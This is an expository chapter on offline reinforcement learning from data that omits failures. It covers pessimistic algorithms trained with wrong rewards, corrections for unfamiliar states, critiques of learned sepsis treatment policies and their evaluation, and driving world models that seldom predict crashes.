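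### Reaching the key with the wrong reward

Besides preventing overestimation, pessimism can help an agent behave well when its training rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in offline datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many agents trained on this data still did the task well and avoided danger.

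The simplest demonstration uses a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The agent takes the best route to the key in 100 of the 500 recorded episodes and walks into the lava in the other 400. The recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are over.

Behaviour cloning copies the most common route and ends up in the lava, for a total reward of −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI scores 0.92, the highest possible total, whether it is trained on the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

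This works because PEVI gives a very low value, say −50, to any state and action with no record at that time step. Under the reversed reward, the lava gives +1 and the key gives −1. The route into the lava is worth about −49, because its record ends early and the missing part counts as −50. The route to the key has a record for all 20 steps and is worth about −1, so the agent goes to the key.

Four-fifths of these episodes ended in disaster, so the grid is not really an example of careful data. The warning came from how the researchers kept the records, which stopped at the lava.

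### When staying in the data is enough

Li, Misra and colleagues explain these results with a two-part theorem. The first part concerns the *survival instinct*, their term for a pessimistic agent's tendency to avoid actions that will eventually take it outside the recorded data. In effect, the agent maximises the recorded reward while staying within that data.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1, and imagine that every step outside the data costs *R*. The records can't rule this out, since they contain no such steps. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that stays in the data, even under this imagined reward. A policy that stays inside averages at least −1 per step. One that spends a fraction *p* of its steps outside averages at most (1 − *p*) − *pR*. Ignoring small errors, the learned policy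 must therefore satisfy

(1 − *p*) − *pR* ≥ −1, which gives *p* ≤ 2/(1 + *R*)

If *R* is 199, the agent spends at most 1% of its steps outside the data. A more pessimistic algorithm meets the condition for a larger *R*, so it leaves the data less often.

The second part concerns whether an agent that stays inside the data performs well. A dataset is 1/*ε*-*positively biased* for a given set of rewards if an agent that stays inside the data earns a true total reward at most *ε* below the best possible, whichever reward in the set it maximises. If the agent solves this constrained problem only to within *δ*, the definition allows an extra shortfall proportional to *δ*. The bias is infinite when the best policy produced all the data, because the agent can then stay inside the data only by following that policy.

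Together, these give the theorem that if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data are positively biased, the agent learns a nearly optimal policy from any reward in the set and rarely leaves the data. The proof assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, and it does not address the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. The theorem also implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, the agent will very probably do so too.

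Careful data can therefore be an advantage for a learner that treats whatever is missing from the data as potentially dangerous. A robot that refuses to go where no hiker went will not fall off the cliff, even though the hikers' tracks don't show that the cliff is dangerous. Li, Misra and colleagues think this is especially valuable where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, such as when a system would have to harm some patients to learn how to avoid harming others.

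### A hopping robot with a reversed reward

The Hopper experiments test this on a harder problem. The true reward gives a point for each step the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed and subtracts a little for effort. The reversed reward penalises staying up and moving forward. The data in this table come from a mediocre policy in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. ATAC is a provably pessimistic algorithm. An expert scores about 100, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

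| Policy | Score | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| The one that produced the data | 44.3 | 457 |
| Behaviour cloning | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, reversed reward | 91.5 | 998 |

In this dataset, a run ends when the robot falls, and its score is almost proportional to its length. An agent that tries only to stay within the data has to copy the recorded behaviour that leads to long runs, in which the robot hops forward well.

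The researchers helped the agents in two ways. First, they deleted the recorded moment of each fall from the data with wrong rewards, which required someone to know what a fall was. Otherwise, lying on the ground would have counted as a familiar state in which the agent could remain. Deleting the falls from the data with the true reward raised ATAC's score only from 84.8 to 88.1, so this step alone doesn't explain the good results. Second, the researchers chose among four levels of pessimism by running trial agents in the simulator and comparing their true scores. A developer without a simulator could not do this safely, because some of the trial agents would fall.

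Not every pessimistic algorithm succeeded. Agents trained by CQL on expert Hopper data with zero rewards fell after about 19 steps. When the data had the true reward but no recorded falls, they still fell after about 18 steps, so the wrong reward was probably not the main cause. The researchers suspect that training becomes less stable without episodes that end in a fall.

The results depend on the data as well as the algorithm. Another Hopper dataset mixes the behaviour of many policies, so a policy can stay within the data in many ways. ATAC's score there fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the reversed one, although the robot still stayed up for about 910 steps. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a runner, every run lasts 1,000 steps, so there are no early endings to learn from. On a mixture of mediocre and expert runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward. With the wrong rewards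 it scored between 41 and 46, well below behaviour cloning's 67.9.

Li, Misra and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe, but their own tests only partly support this. They took 16 datasets of simulated robots, deleted every step that had a safety cost, and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, one of them right at the limit. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which could also learn from the unsafe steps, did so on 7. But on the hardest tasks, ATAC's cost was nearly six times the limit.

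Agents that stay close to the data also learn its faults. If every recorded driver cuts the same corner, a new reward that penalises this may change the agent's behaviour little, because driving properly would require actions that aren't in the data. The researchers recommend routinely training algorithms with wrong rewards as a check, since a high benchmark score may be due more to the data than to the reward.

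### Outside the data

Because the records contain no rewards for unknown states, pessimism cannot rank them, and it gives a cliff edge and an unvisited meadow the same low value. This doesn't matter while the robot can stay on the hikers' track. But if a fallen tree blocks the track, the robot has no basis for choosing a way round, and conservative extrapolation would choose only by distance from the track.

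A robot can also end up by accident in states its training data doesn't cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three causes: the policy takes an unfamiliar action, chance leads to a new state, or something such as wind or a person pushes the robot. Standard offline training updates the policy only in recorded states, so its behaviour in other states is arbitrary and may take the robot still further from the data.

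PessORL, which Li, Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends CQL's penalty from actions to states. It trains several models of how the world responds to actions and treats a state as unfamiliar if their predictions disagree. Training then lowers the values of unfamiliar states and raises those of recorded ones, so that the agent prefers to return to recorded states. With a large enough penalty, the average value of unfamiliar states is provably below that of recorded states.

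The researchers also prove that if the algorithm knows the exact rewards and effects of actions, the learned values never exceed the true ones anywhere. They acknowledge that with real data, no such guarantee is possible outside the records. Lowering the value of an unfamiliar state discourages the agent from entering it, but doesn't directly show which action leads back out.

SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, trains that action. On the headland, it would work like this:

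1. Take a recorded step, in which a hiker 3 metres from the edge moves one point further along the track.
2. Shift her starting position at random, for example to 2 metres from the edge.
3. Use a learned dynamics model to predict where each action would lead from there.
4. Train the policy to choose an action that leads to the point on the track that the hiker actually reached.

SCAS gives each example a weight of *e*^(*α*·(value of next state − value of current state)). If *α* is 1, a step to a state worth one point more counts about 2.7 times as much as a step between states of equal value, and a step to a state worth one point less counts about 0.37 times as much. Earlier methods tried to bring the agent back to recorded states without regard to their value, so they could return it to low-value ones. On a HalfCheetah dataset, SCAS stayed almost entirely within the recorded states and avoided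 those of low value, while CQL sometimes reached unfamiliar states of extremely low value.

SCAS prepares a robot only for pushes about as large as the random shifts in training, and only where a single action can bring it back. Like VINS, it relies on a dynamics model to predict the effects of actions that no hiker took from the spot where the robot ends up. If the ground slopes towards the edge at 2 metres, a model trained on the flat track may wrongly predict an easy step back.

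### Telling harmless novelty from harmful

Refusing everything unfamiliar also means refusing improvements. Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing methods discourage all unrecorded actions indiscriminately. Their algorithm, ADAC, judges an action by the state it is likely to lead to:

advantage = value of the predicted next state − threshold

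ADAC sets the threshold by sampling 25 actions that the recorded policy might take, predicting where each would lead, and taking a chosen quantile of the resulting values. The Bellman update then adds a bonus for unrecorded actions that score above the threshold and a penalty for those that score below it. A higher quantile makes the agent more cautious. At the time, ADAC's results were the best on almost all the D4RL tasks in the study.

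With data from careful people, however, this test could bring back the original error, because the values and the predictions come from the same records. The straight-line value function for the headland gives −26 at 3 metres from the edge and −24 at 2 metres. If all the recorded actions keep the hiker at 3 metres, a step towards the cliff exceeds the threshold and receives a bonus. The D4RL results offer limited reassurance, because the benchmark tasks were not designed to test for dangers that every recorded policy had avoided.

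*Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, which accepts an unrecorded action if it leads to a recorded state. Suppose two tracks run a metre apart, one with a good beginning and the other with a good ending. No hiker ever crossed between them, so a method that allows only recorded actions would keep the robot on one track. Under the new test, the robot can start on the first track and cross to the second.

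This rule suits careful data better, because it rejects a step towards the cliff, which leads to an unrecorded state. It still rejects a safe new footbridge, and it depends on correctly predicting where an action leads. If a narrow gully separates the two tracks, a model that has never seen anyone fall may predict that the robot will land on the other side. In practice, the algorithm approximates the rule with a cautious estimate from several value functions, so an error they all share could let a dangerous action through.

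### Rescues missing from the recorded actions

Pessimism can correct for a risk that experts' preventive actions hide, if the data record those actions. If drivers always brake for pedestrians, the records contain no examples of driving on, so a pessimistic learner gives driving on a low value.

Pessimism loses its protective effect if someone else performs the rescue and the log omits it. Suppose a warehouse robot often heads towards people at full speed, and a supervisor stops it each time with a separate emergency brake. The log records the robot's command, "keep going", followed by a harmless outcome. Some pessimistic algorithms, including PEVI, subtract a penalty of *β*/√*n* from the value of an action with *n* records. If *β* is 10 and the log contains 10,000 examples of "keep going" and 25 of "slow down", the penalties are 0.1 and 2. The penalties then favour the dangerous command,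 and each further rescue reduces the penalty on "keep going". A hospital dataset that lists drug doses but omits extra nursing care can have the same problem.

One remedy is to log the supervisor's braking as an action. Another, which follows from the lava grid, is to end the record at the moment of the rescue, so that the learner treats the missing part as the worst case. Li, Misra and colleagues note that interventions that cut dangerous runs short can create a positive data bias. If the log instead continues to the harmless ending, the same interventions make the danger look safe. Cutting the record would also penalise situations in which the supervisor braked unnecessarily, and it requires a log that shows when she stepped in.

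## Learned treatment policies for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can lower blood pressure to a lethal level. Intensive-care doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about the right doses. This disagreement is useful for offline reinforcement learning because the records show similar patients receiving different treatments.

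### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it on 80% of 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston intensive-care records. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They prepared the data in four steps:

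1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Group similar steps into 750 clusters, each of which counts as one state.
3. Sort the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, starting at none, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

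An algorithm called policy iteration then chose an action for every state. It starts with a random policy, calculates how patients in each state would fare under it, switches to whichever action looks best in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The only reward came at the end of a record and was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. It was discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

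In the outside data, which recorded only survival to hospital discharge, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Deaths were rarest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the treatment it chose was on average reliably better than the doctors'.

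Converting these values into death rates shows how large the claimed benefit was. Over 14 steps, about the average length of a Boston record, the discount reduces the final reward to 87% of its full value. A value of 56.9 then implies that about 17% of patients die, close to the actual 16.4%, while 84.5 implies about 1.4%. Even with no discount, 84.5 would imply a death rate of about 8%, half the actual rate. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had all failed, so the claim that adjusting two existing treatments would bring a benefit this large needs strong evidence.

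### Two opposite distortions

Good care can make a dangerous state look mild, as it may have done for asthma in the pneumonia model. The AI Clinician chose only fluids and vasopressors, but septic patients may also need surgery to drain an infection. Suppose surgeons operate on nearly everyone who has an abscess:

| State | Death rate without surgery | Death rate with surgery | Share operated on | Recorded death rate |
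|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abscess | 50% | 10% | 95% | 12% |
| Infection that surgery can't help | 15% | – | 0% | 15% |

A model trained on data that omit the surgery will rate the abscess as the milder state, even though it would be by far the deadlier of the two in a hospital with no surgeon on call.

The four-hour steps can hide danger too. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within a single step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and vasopressors given for no apparent reason. The reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), accepts that four hours is coarse and describes it as a compromise with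 the available data.

The opposite distortion arises because doctors give the most treatment to the patients most likely to die. In this example, treatment lowers the death rate of both mildly and severely ill patients:

| | Untreated | Deaths | Treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Severely ill | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 1,000 | 364 (36.4%) |

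Overall, treated patients die more than three times as often as untreated ones. A policy that couldn't tell mild from severe illness would treat nobody, and deaths would rise from 469 to 650. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, suggests this is a plausible reason observational studies of early vasopressors disagree.

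A learner can avoid the second error if its states separate patients by severity. The AI Clinician's 48 variables include many signs of severity, but the separation also depends much on how the records are clustered into states. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, grouped similar records into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

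### Little treatment for the sickest patients

Gottesman and colleagues worked with 19,275 of the Boston patients. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for people with very high SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. Confounding made the usual treatment look bad. With no data on similar patients who went untreated, the algorithm also overestimated the value of options that doctors rarely or never tried, and ranked them above treatments with a known, poor outcome.

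Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, were co-authors of that critique, and they built a safeguard into their system by dropping rare transitions. In their 2019 reply, they report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This answers the charge that the system mostly recommends treatments doctors don't use, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time or less. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) grouped patients differently and found two groups in which doctors never gave the treatment combination that the AI Clinician recommended.

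Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of 15 hours while the policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that the example is cherry-picked and comes from a different model trained on different patients. They add that the real doctors also left this patient's pressure very low for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The objection is fair, because one patient can show that this kind of method may produce such advice, but not how often the AI Clinician does. On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

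### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

A more serious problem is how anyone could know whether a learned policy is better. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's value from records of decisions made under another policy. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of *importance sampling*, which resembles the reweighting used to estimate untreated risk. Each patient gets a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy gives the recorded treatment ÷ chance that doctors give it)

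The policy's estimated value is then the weighted average of the patients' rewards. If the new policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, a patient's weight becomes zero when the doctors make even one different decision. If doctors choose the advised treatment half the time, the chance that they match the policy at every step is 1 in 8 for a patient with three steps and 1 in 8,192 for a patient with 13.

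Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

If 3 of 25 matched patients died, the estimated death rate would be 12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%. That interval includes the 21% death rate under the doctors' actual care. It is also too narrow, because it doesn't account for the unequal weights and the unusually short stays.

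The AI Clinician's developers avoided zero weights by evaluating a slightly random version of the policy, which follows the advice 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, one departure from the advice still makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than a match. Gottesman and colleagues counted matches for their own policy, so the AI Clinician's effective number of patients may differ, but the same mechanism reduces it.

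Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of never giving any drug usually scored higher than the doctors in the AI Clinician's own evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues reply that only patients who received no drugs can count towards that policy's score, and these are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their explanation of the zero-drug result is convincing, but the AI Clinician's score could still be biased. Patients whose doctors happened to follow its advice throughout could be unusually healthy, or have unusually short stays, whatever drugs they received.

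The estimate also depends on how the analyst models the doctors' behaviour. When the developers kept the AI policy fixed and modelled the doctors in 500 different ways, the cautious estimate for the AI beat the optimistic estimate for the doctors in 66.4% of them. In the other third, the data did not clearly separate the AI from the doctors.

Simulating patients with a learned model avoids the shortage of matches but introduces its own upward bias in the estimated value of a policy. In Gottesman and colleagues' version, which discounted future rewards more heavily, a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 50 for typical stays. The model valued the learned policy at about 70, which would require saving every patient and cutting the average stay by more than half.

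The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommended ones is even weaker evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone both produced the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. This happens because sicker patients receive larger doses, while most recommended doses are close to zero on the scale of the graph. Komorowski and colleagues also concede that their graph averaged the gap over each stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

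The system's developers have consistently said that it is a proof of concept and not ready for clinical use. Gottesman and colleagues advise evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do, and suggest that a policy offer several acceptable treatments for each patient state. Many more recorded patients would then have received a treatment the policy allows, and the doctor would keep the final choice.

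### Learning which treatments to avoid

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying treatments to avoid, a more modest goal than finding the best one. A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next.

For treatment *a* in state *s*, let *D* be the chance that it leads to a dead-end and *F* the chance that the patient dies immediately. The security condition on a policy *π* is

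if *D* + *F* ≥ *λ*, then *π*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 − *λ*

If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. The condition also applies to giving no drugs, which is one of the 25 treatments.

Nobody knows *D* and *F* in advance, so the method learns an action-value function Q with a special reward: −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, for the ideal Q,

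−Q(*s*, *a*) = *D* + *F* + *M*

where *M* is the chance that the patient avoids both outcomes but dies later despite the best possible care. −Q is therefore the lowest achievable risk of death after that treatment. Since *M* can't be negative, a policy that keeps *π*(*s*, *a*) at or below 1 + Q(*s*, *a*) always meets the condition. For example, if *D* is 30%, *F* is 5% and *M* is 10%, Q is −0.45 and the policy may choose the treatment at most 55% of the time. In a true dead-end the limit is zero for every treatment, so the rule can help only before the patient gets there.

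As a check on the first network, a second learns from recoveries, with a reward of +1 for each. Fatemi and colleagues trained both on Boston records of 19,611 septic patients, of whom 1,881 died, and held back 20% of the patients for testing. The system raised a red flag on a state when the median value across the 25 treatments was below −0.25 on the first network and below 0.75 on the second.

| Finding | Patients who died | False positives among survivors |
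|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged as harmful 24 hours before death | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients already in a suspected dead-end up to 48 hours before death | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Because the test set had 2,660 survivors and only 282 deaths, even a low false-positive rate can make a large share of the flags false. Applied to all of these patients, the rates in the second row would give about 8 correct flags and 5 false ones, and a state that 5 in 13 patients survive is not a dead-end. The threshold explains part of the gap between theory and practice, because the proof concerns a value of −1 and the flag is raised at −0.25. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to read a red flag as a mathematical dead-end or use one as a reason to withhold treatment.

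Fatemi and colleagues also examined 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around each patient's first flag. Estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the treatments given scored lower than the five highest-scoring ones. They infer that better treatments were available. They may be right, but the five highest of 25 noisy estimates would exceed a typical one even if all the treatments worked equally well. The two groups had similar organ-failure scores before the flag, but they could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

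### When good care leaves few deaths to learn from

Recorded deaths show a danger only where care failed to prevent it. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a state in which their blood pressure is collapsing, all of them get vasopressors at once, and 20 die. The method would correctly find that this state is not a dead-end, since treatment saves nearly everyone. But if 60% would have died without vasopressors, the correct value for withholding them is about −0.6, and the records contain no case in which they were withheld. A network that generalises from the outcomes recorded in this state might estimate −0.02 instead. The security rule would then allow a policy to withhold the drug up to 98% of the time.

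If doctors had been late with 50 of these patients and 30 had died, the network could have learned from those cases. The method therefore learns most where care was uneven. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably still extrapolate, and note that such networks tend to overestimate values, which means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Pessimism would discourage withholding the drug, along with every other unrecorded treatment.

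Recorded deaths can also make a state look more hopeless than it is. In this study, "death" meant the last record of a patient who did not survive, including cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors always stop treating patients in some state, all of those patients die, and the state will look like a dead-end even if further treatment would have saved some of them. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude cases of withdrawn treatment because doctors who have stopped treating a patient are no longer trying to maximise survival.

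The "dire outcomes" label for pneumonia counted crises as bad outcomes. Doing the same for sepsis, with crises such as emergency intubations, would reveal some of the danger that good care hides.

### Tests on new patients

Evidence for learned sepsis policies still comes mainly from old records. Imperial College London registered two prospective studies of the AI Clinician. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists one as still enrolling. In the other, senior intensive-care doctors were to evaluate the system as it ran in real time, with 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, says the study was planned to finish in June 2023 and lists its current status as "unknown". Both studies are observational, so they could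 show whether doctors find the advice sensible but not whether following it saves lives.

Randomised trials are testing treatment strategies similar to those the algorithms recommend. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes a trial of 1,000 emergency patients who receive either less fluid with early vasopressors, as the AI Clinician tended to recommend, or more fluid with later vasopressors. A good result for the first group would make the AI Clinician's general approach more credible, but it would not validate the 750 separate recommendations, because the trial assigns one broad strategy to everyone in a group.

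A newer learned policy addresses a narrower question that is easier to test. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second drug, for patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the policy would have added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy died less often, but this comparison again comes from old records. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, urges caution because the apparent benefit is larger than trials would suggest. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no effect. The guide adds that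 earlier studies give some support to the idea that timing matters.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to add vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4, and has them switch strategies while it runs. The higher threshold is close to what doctors did in the OVISS records, and the lower one starts vasopressin earlier than the algorithm advised. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold for an individual patient, which may shrink any difference between the groups.

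Researchers continue to train new policies on old records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose steroid doses, training on Boston data and validating on a multi-hospital American database. The method's pessimistic value estimates don't correct for the bias created when doctors gave steroids mainly to the patients who worried them most, and the second set of hospital records may contain the same bias.

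## Driving world models that fail to imagine collisions

A driving log records only what happened after the action the driver took. A driving world model can predict, as video, what would happen after other actions, so a computer can compare several manoeuvres before the car makes any of them. The comparison is useful only if the predicted video of a dangerous manoeuvre shows the danger.

### From a planned path to a score

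Many driving world models are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to recorded videos, and a neural network learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the current camera image and the planned path. Different starting noise produces a different video, so the model can predict several outcomes for the same manoeuvre.

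The model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* generates 25 frames covering about four seconds. Another program finds the other road users in those frames, estimates their distance from the car and scores the path:

score = safety × (5 × margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

*Safety* is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car. Otherwise it is at most 0.5, and lower the sooner the close approach happens. For example, it is 0.125 if the approach happens at one second. *Margin* falls if somebody comes within a metre. *Progress* normally rewards moving forward, but it rewards slowing down if the model predicts that carrying on would be dangerous. *Comfort* penalises harsh acceleration and braking.

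Every part of the score except comfort depends on the generated video. In one example, a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead. With videos from the study's new model, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98. With videos from Vista, a widely used earlier model, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the same formula selected driving on.

### Half a second before impact

To find out how often this happens, the researchers took 100 accidents involving the camera car from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. Vista and GEM, another earlier model, received one camera frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. Reviewers who did not know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a collision.

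Both models generated more collisions at shorter lead times, but few at any lead time. With half a second left before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Each model also generated a false collision in 1 of 50 ordinary clips from the same collection.

The difficulty of seeing far ahead can't explain this. A car approaching a stationary one at 10 metres per second is 5 metres away half a second before impact, and by then even full braking can't prevent contact.

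Most often, the videos avoided the crash because the camera car left its instructed path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In many others, the gap stopped closing because both vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze. These two errors accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In the remaining collision-free videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared. In one scene where a van crossed the camera car's path, the van vanished in Vista's video and the camera car stopped in GEM's.

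The camera car's unrequested stop looks like masked risk. The input path led to a crash, but the output showed the car doing what a careful driver would have done.

### Why driving on looks safe

World models learn from paths that drivers chose after looking at the road, so the path carries information about the road. Suppose a driver approaches a parked van 100 times. A child steps out from behind it 10 times, and each time the driver sees the child early and brakes. The other 90 times, the driver drives on. No child appears in any record of driving on, so a model asked to predict the result of driving on will show an empty road, even though the chance that a child steps out is still 10%.

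*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for avoiding this error. Predicting from a recorded action gives the effect of imposing that action only if the driver's choice reveals nothing about the world beyond what the model has already seen. Seeing a pedestrian may not be enough to meet this condition, because careful drivers carry on past a pedestrian only when she is going to wait or has time to cross. The model could learn that when a car drives on, the pedestrian stays out of the way.

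Zhang and colleagues examined a related question, what would have happened in a particular recorded episode if the car had acted differently. They found the true answer by replaying the same events under another action in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two existing world models received only the events before the action changed, and their predictions failed to match the replays. In one case, a red car that pulled out of a side street in the recording was missing from the prediction.

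Zhang and colleagues move what the camera later recorded into the new viewpoint and leave the world model to fill in what the camera never saw. This recovered much of the missing material without retraining. The method suits investigating incidents, where the full recording exists. It might also turn near-accidents into crash examples by showing what the camera would have recorded if the driver had not braked. It assumes everyone else would have behaved the same way, which the researchers consider reasonable for about a second.

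### Training on real accidents

*Breaking survivorship bias* introduces a "neutral world model" trained partly on recordings of actual crashes. Its training set had 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes, a standard research dataset, and 7,939 clips from MM-AU. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 contained a crash and 1,745 showed calmer driving from earlier in the same videos. Most clips showed the car going straight or barely moving, so the researchers used each turning clip five times. After this adjustment, 41% of the training examples contained a crash.

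They also changed what counts as an error. A pedestrian may occupy a small part of the picture, so a loss that weights every part equally depends mostly on the background. In simplified form, the new loss is

loss = sum over parts of the video of (1 + *b*) × (prediction error)²

where *b* is larger in areas occupied by road users and close to zero elsewhere. The background keeps its full weight, which helps to preserve the quality of routine scenes.

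| Share of videos showing a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accidents, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 ordinary clips from MM-AU | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

The ordinary MM-AU clips test whether the model has learned to associate the look of dashcam footage with crashes. The result suggests it mostly hasn't, but the 8% represents only 4 clips, and the 95% interval is about 3% to 19%.

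Some of the improvement may come from the design of the test. The neutral model had trained on other videos from the same collection. The path given to each model also came from the accident itself and continued past the impact, so a car's sudden stop could hint at a crash. The study reports no version trained without accident videos, so the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the loss and other design choices. The researchers tested the loss separately only on how closely generated road users followed preset paths, where it helped, especially with pedestrians.

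### Choosing between two paths

In a test on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving, driving policies proposed the paths, which avoids the hint from the accident path. In each of 200 scenes, one policy's path scored above 0.9 and another's scored below 0.2. Choosing between the two paths with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 using the neutral model's videos and 0.959 for always picking the better path.

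These averages imply that Vista's videos led to the better path roughly 58% to 66% of the time and the neutral model's videos 77% to 82% of the time, depending on how badly the worse paths scored. Choosing at random would be right half the time. The neutral model is clearly better than Vista, but it still leads to the wrong choice in about one in five of these scenes, which the researchers picked because the policies disagreed.

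In the field test, a person drove a van at 2 to 4 metres per second towards a dummy on a wheeled cart. A helper pulled the cart across the road, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers took ten moments from each of six trials, five before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. At each moment, the system had to choose between driving on and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

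| Correct choices | Before the crossing | During the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model's three errors were all decisions to brake at the last moment before the dummy moved, so a passenger would have felt an early stop. Vista's errors would have sent the van towards a pedestrian. But the evidence comes from only six crossings, and ten moments from the same crossing are not independent tests. The system also made its choices from recordings. The model takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

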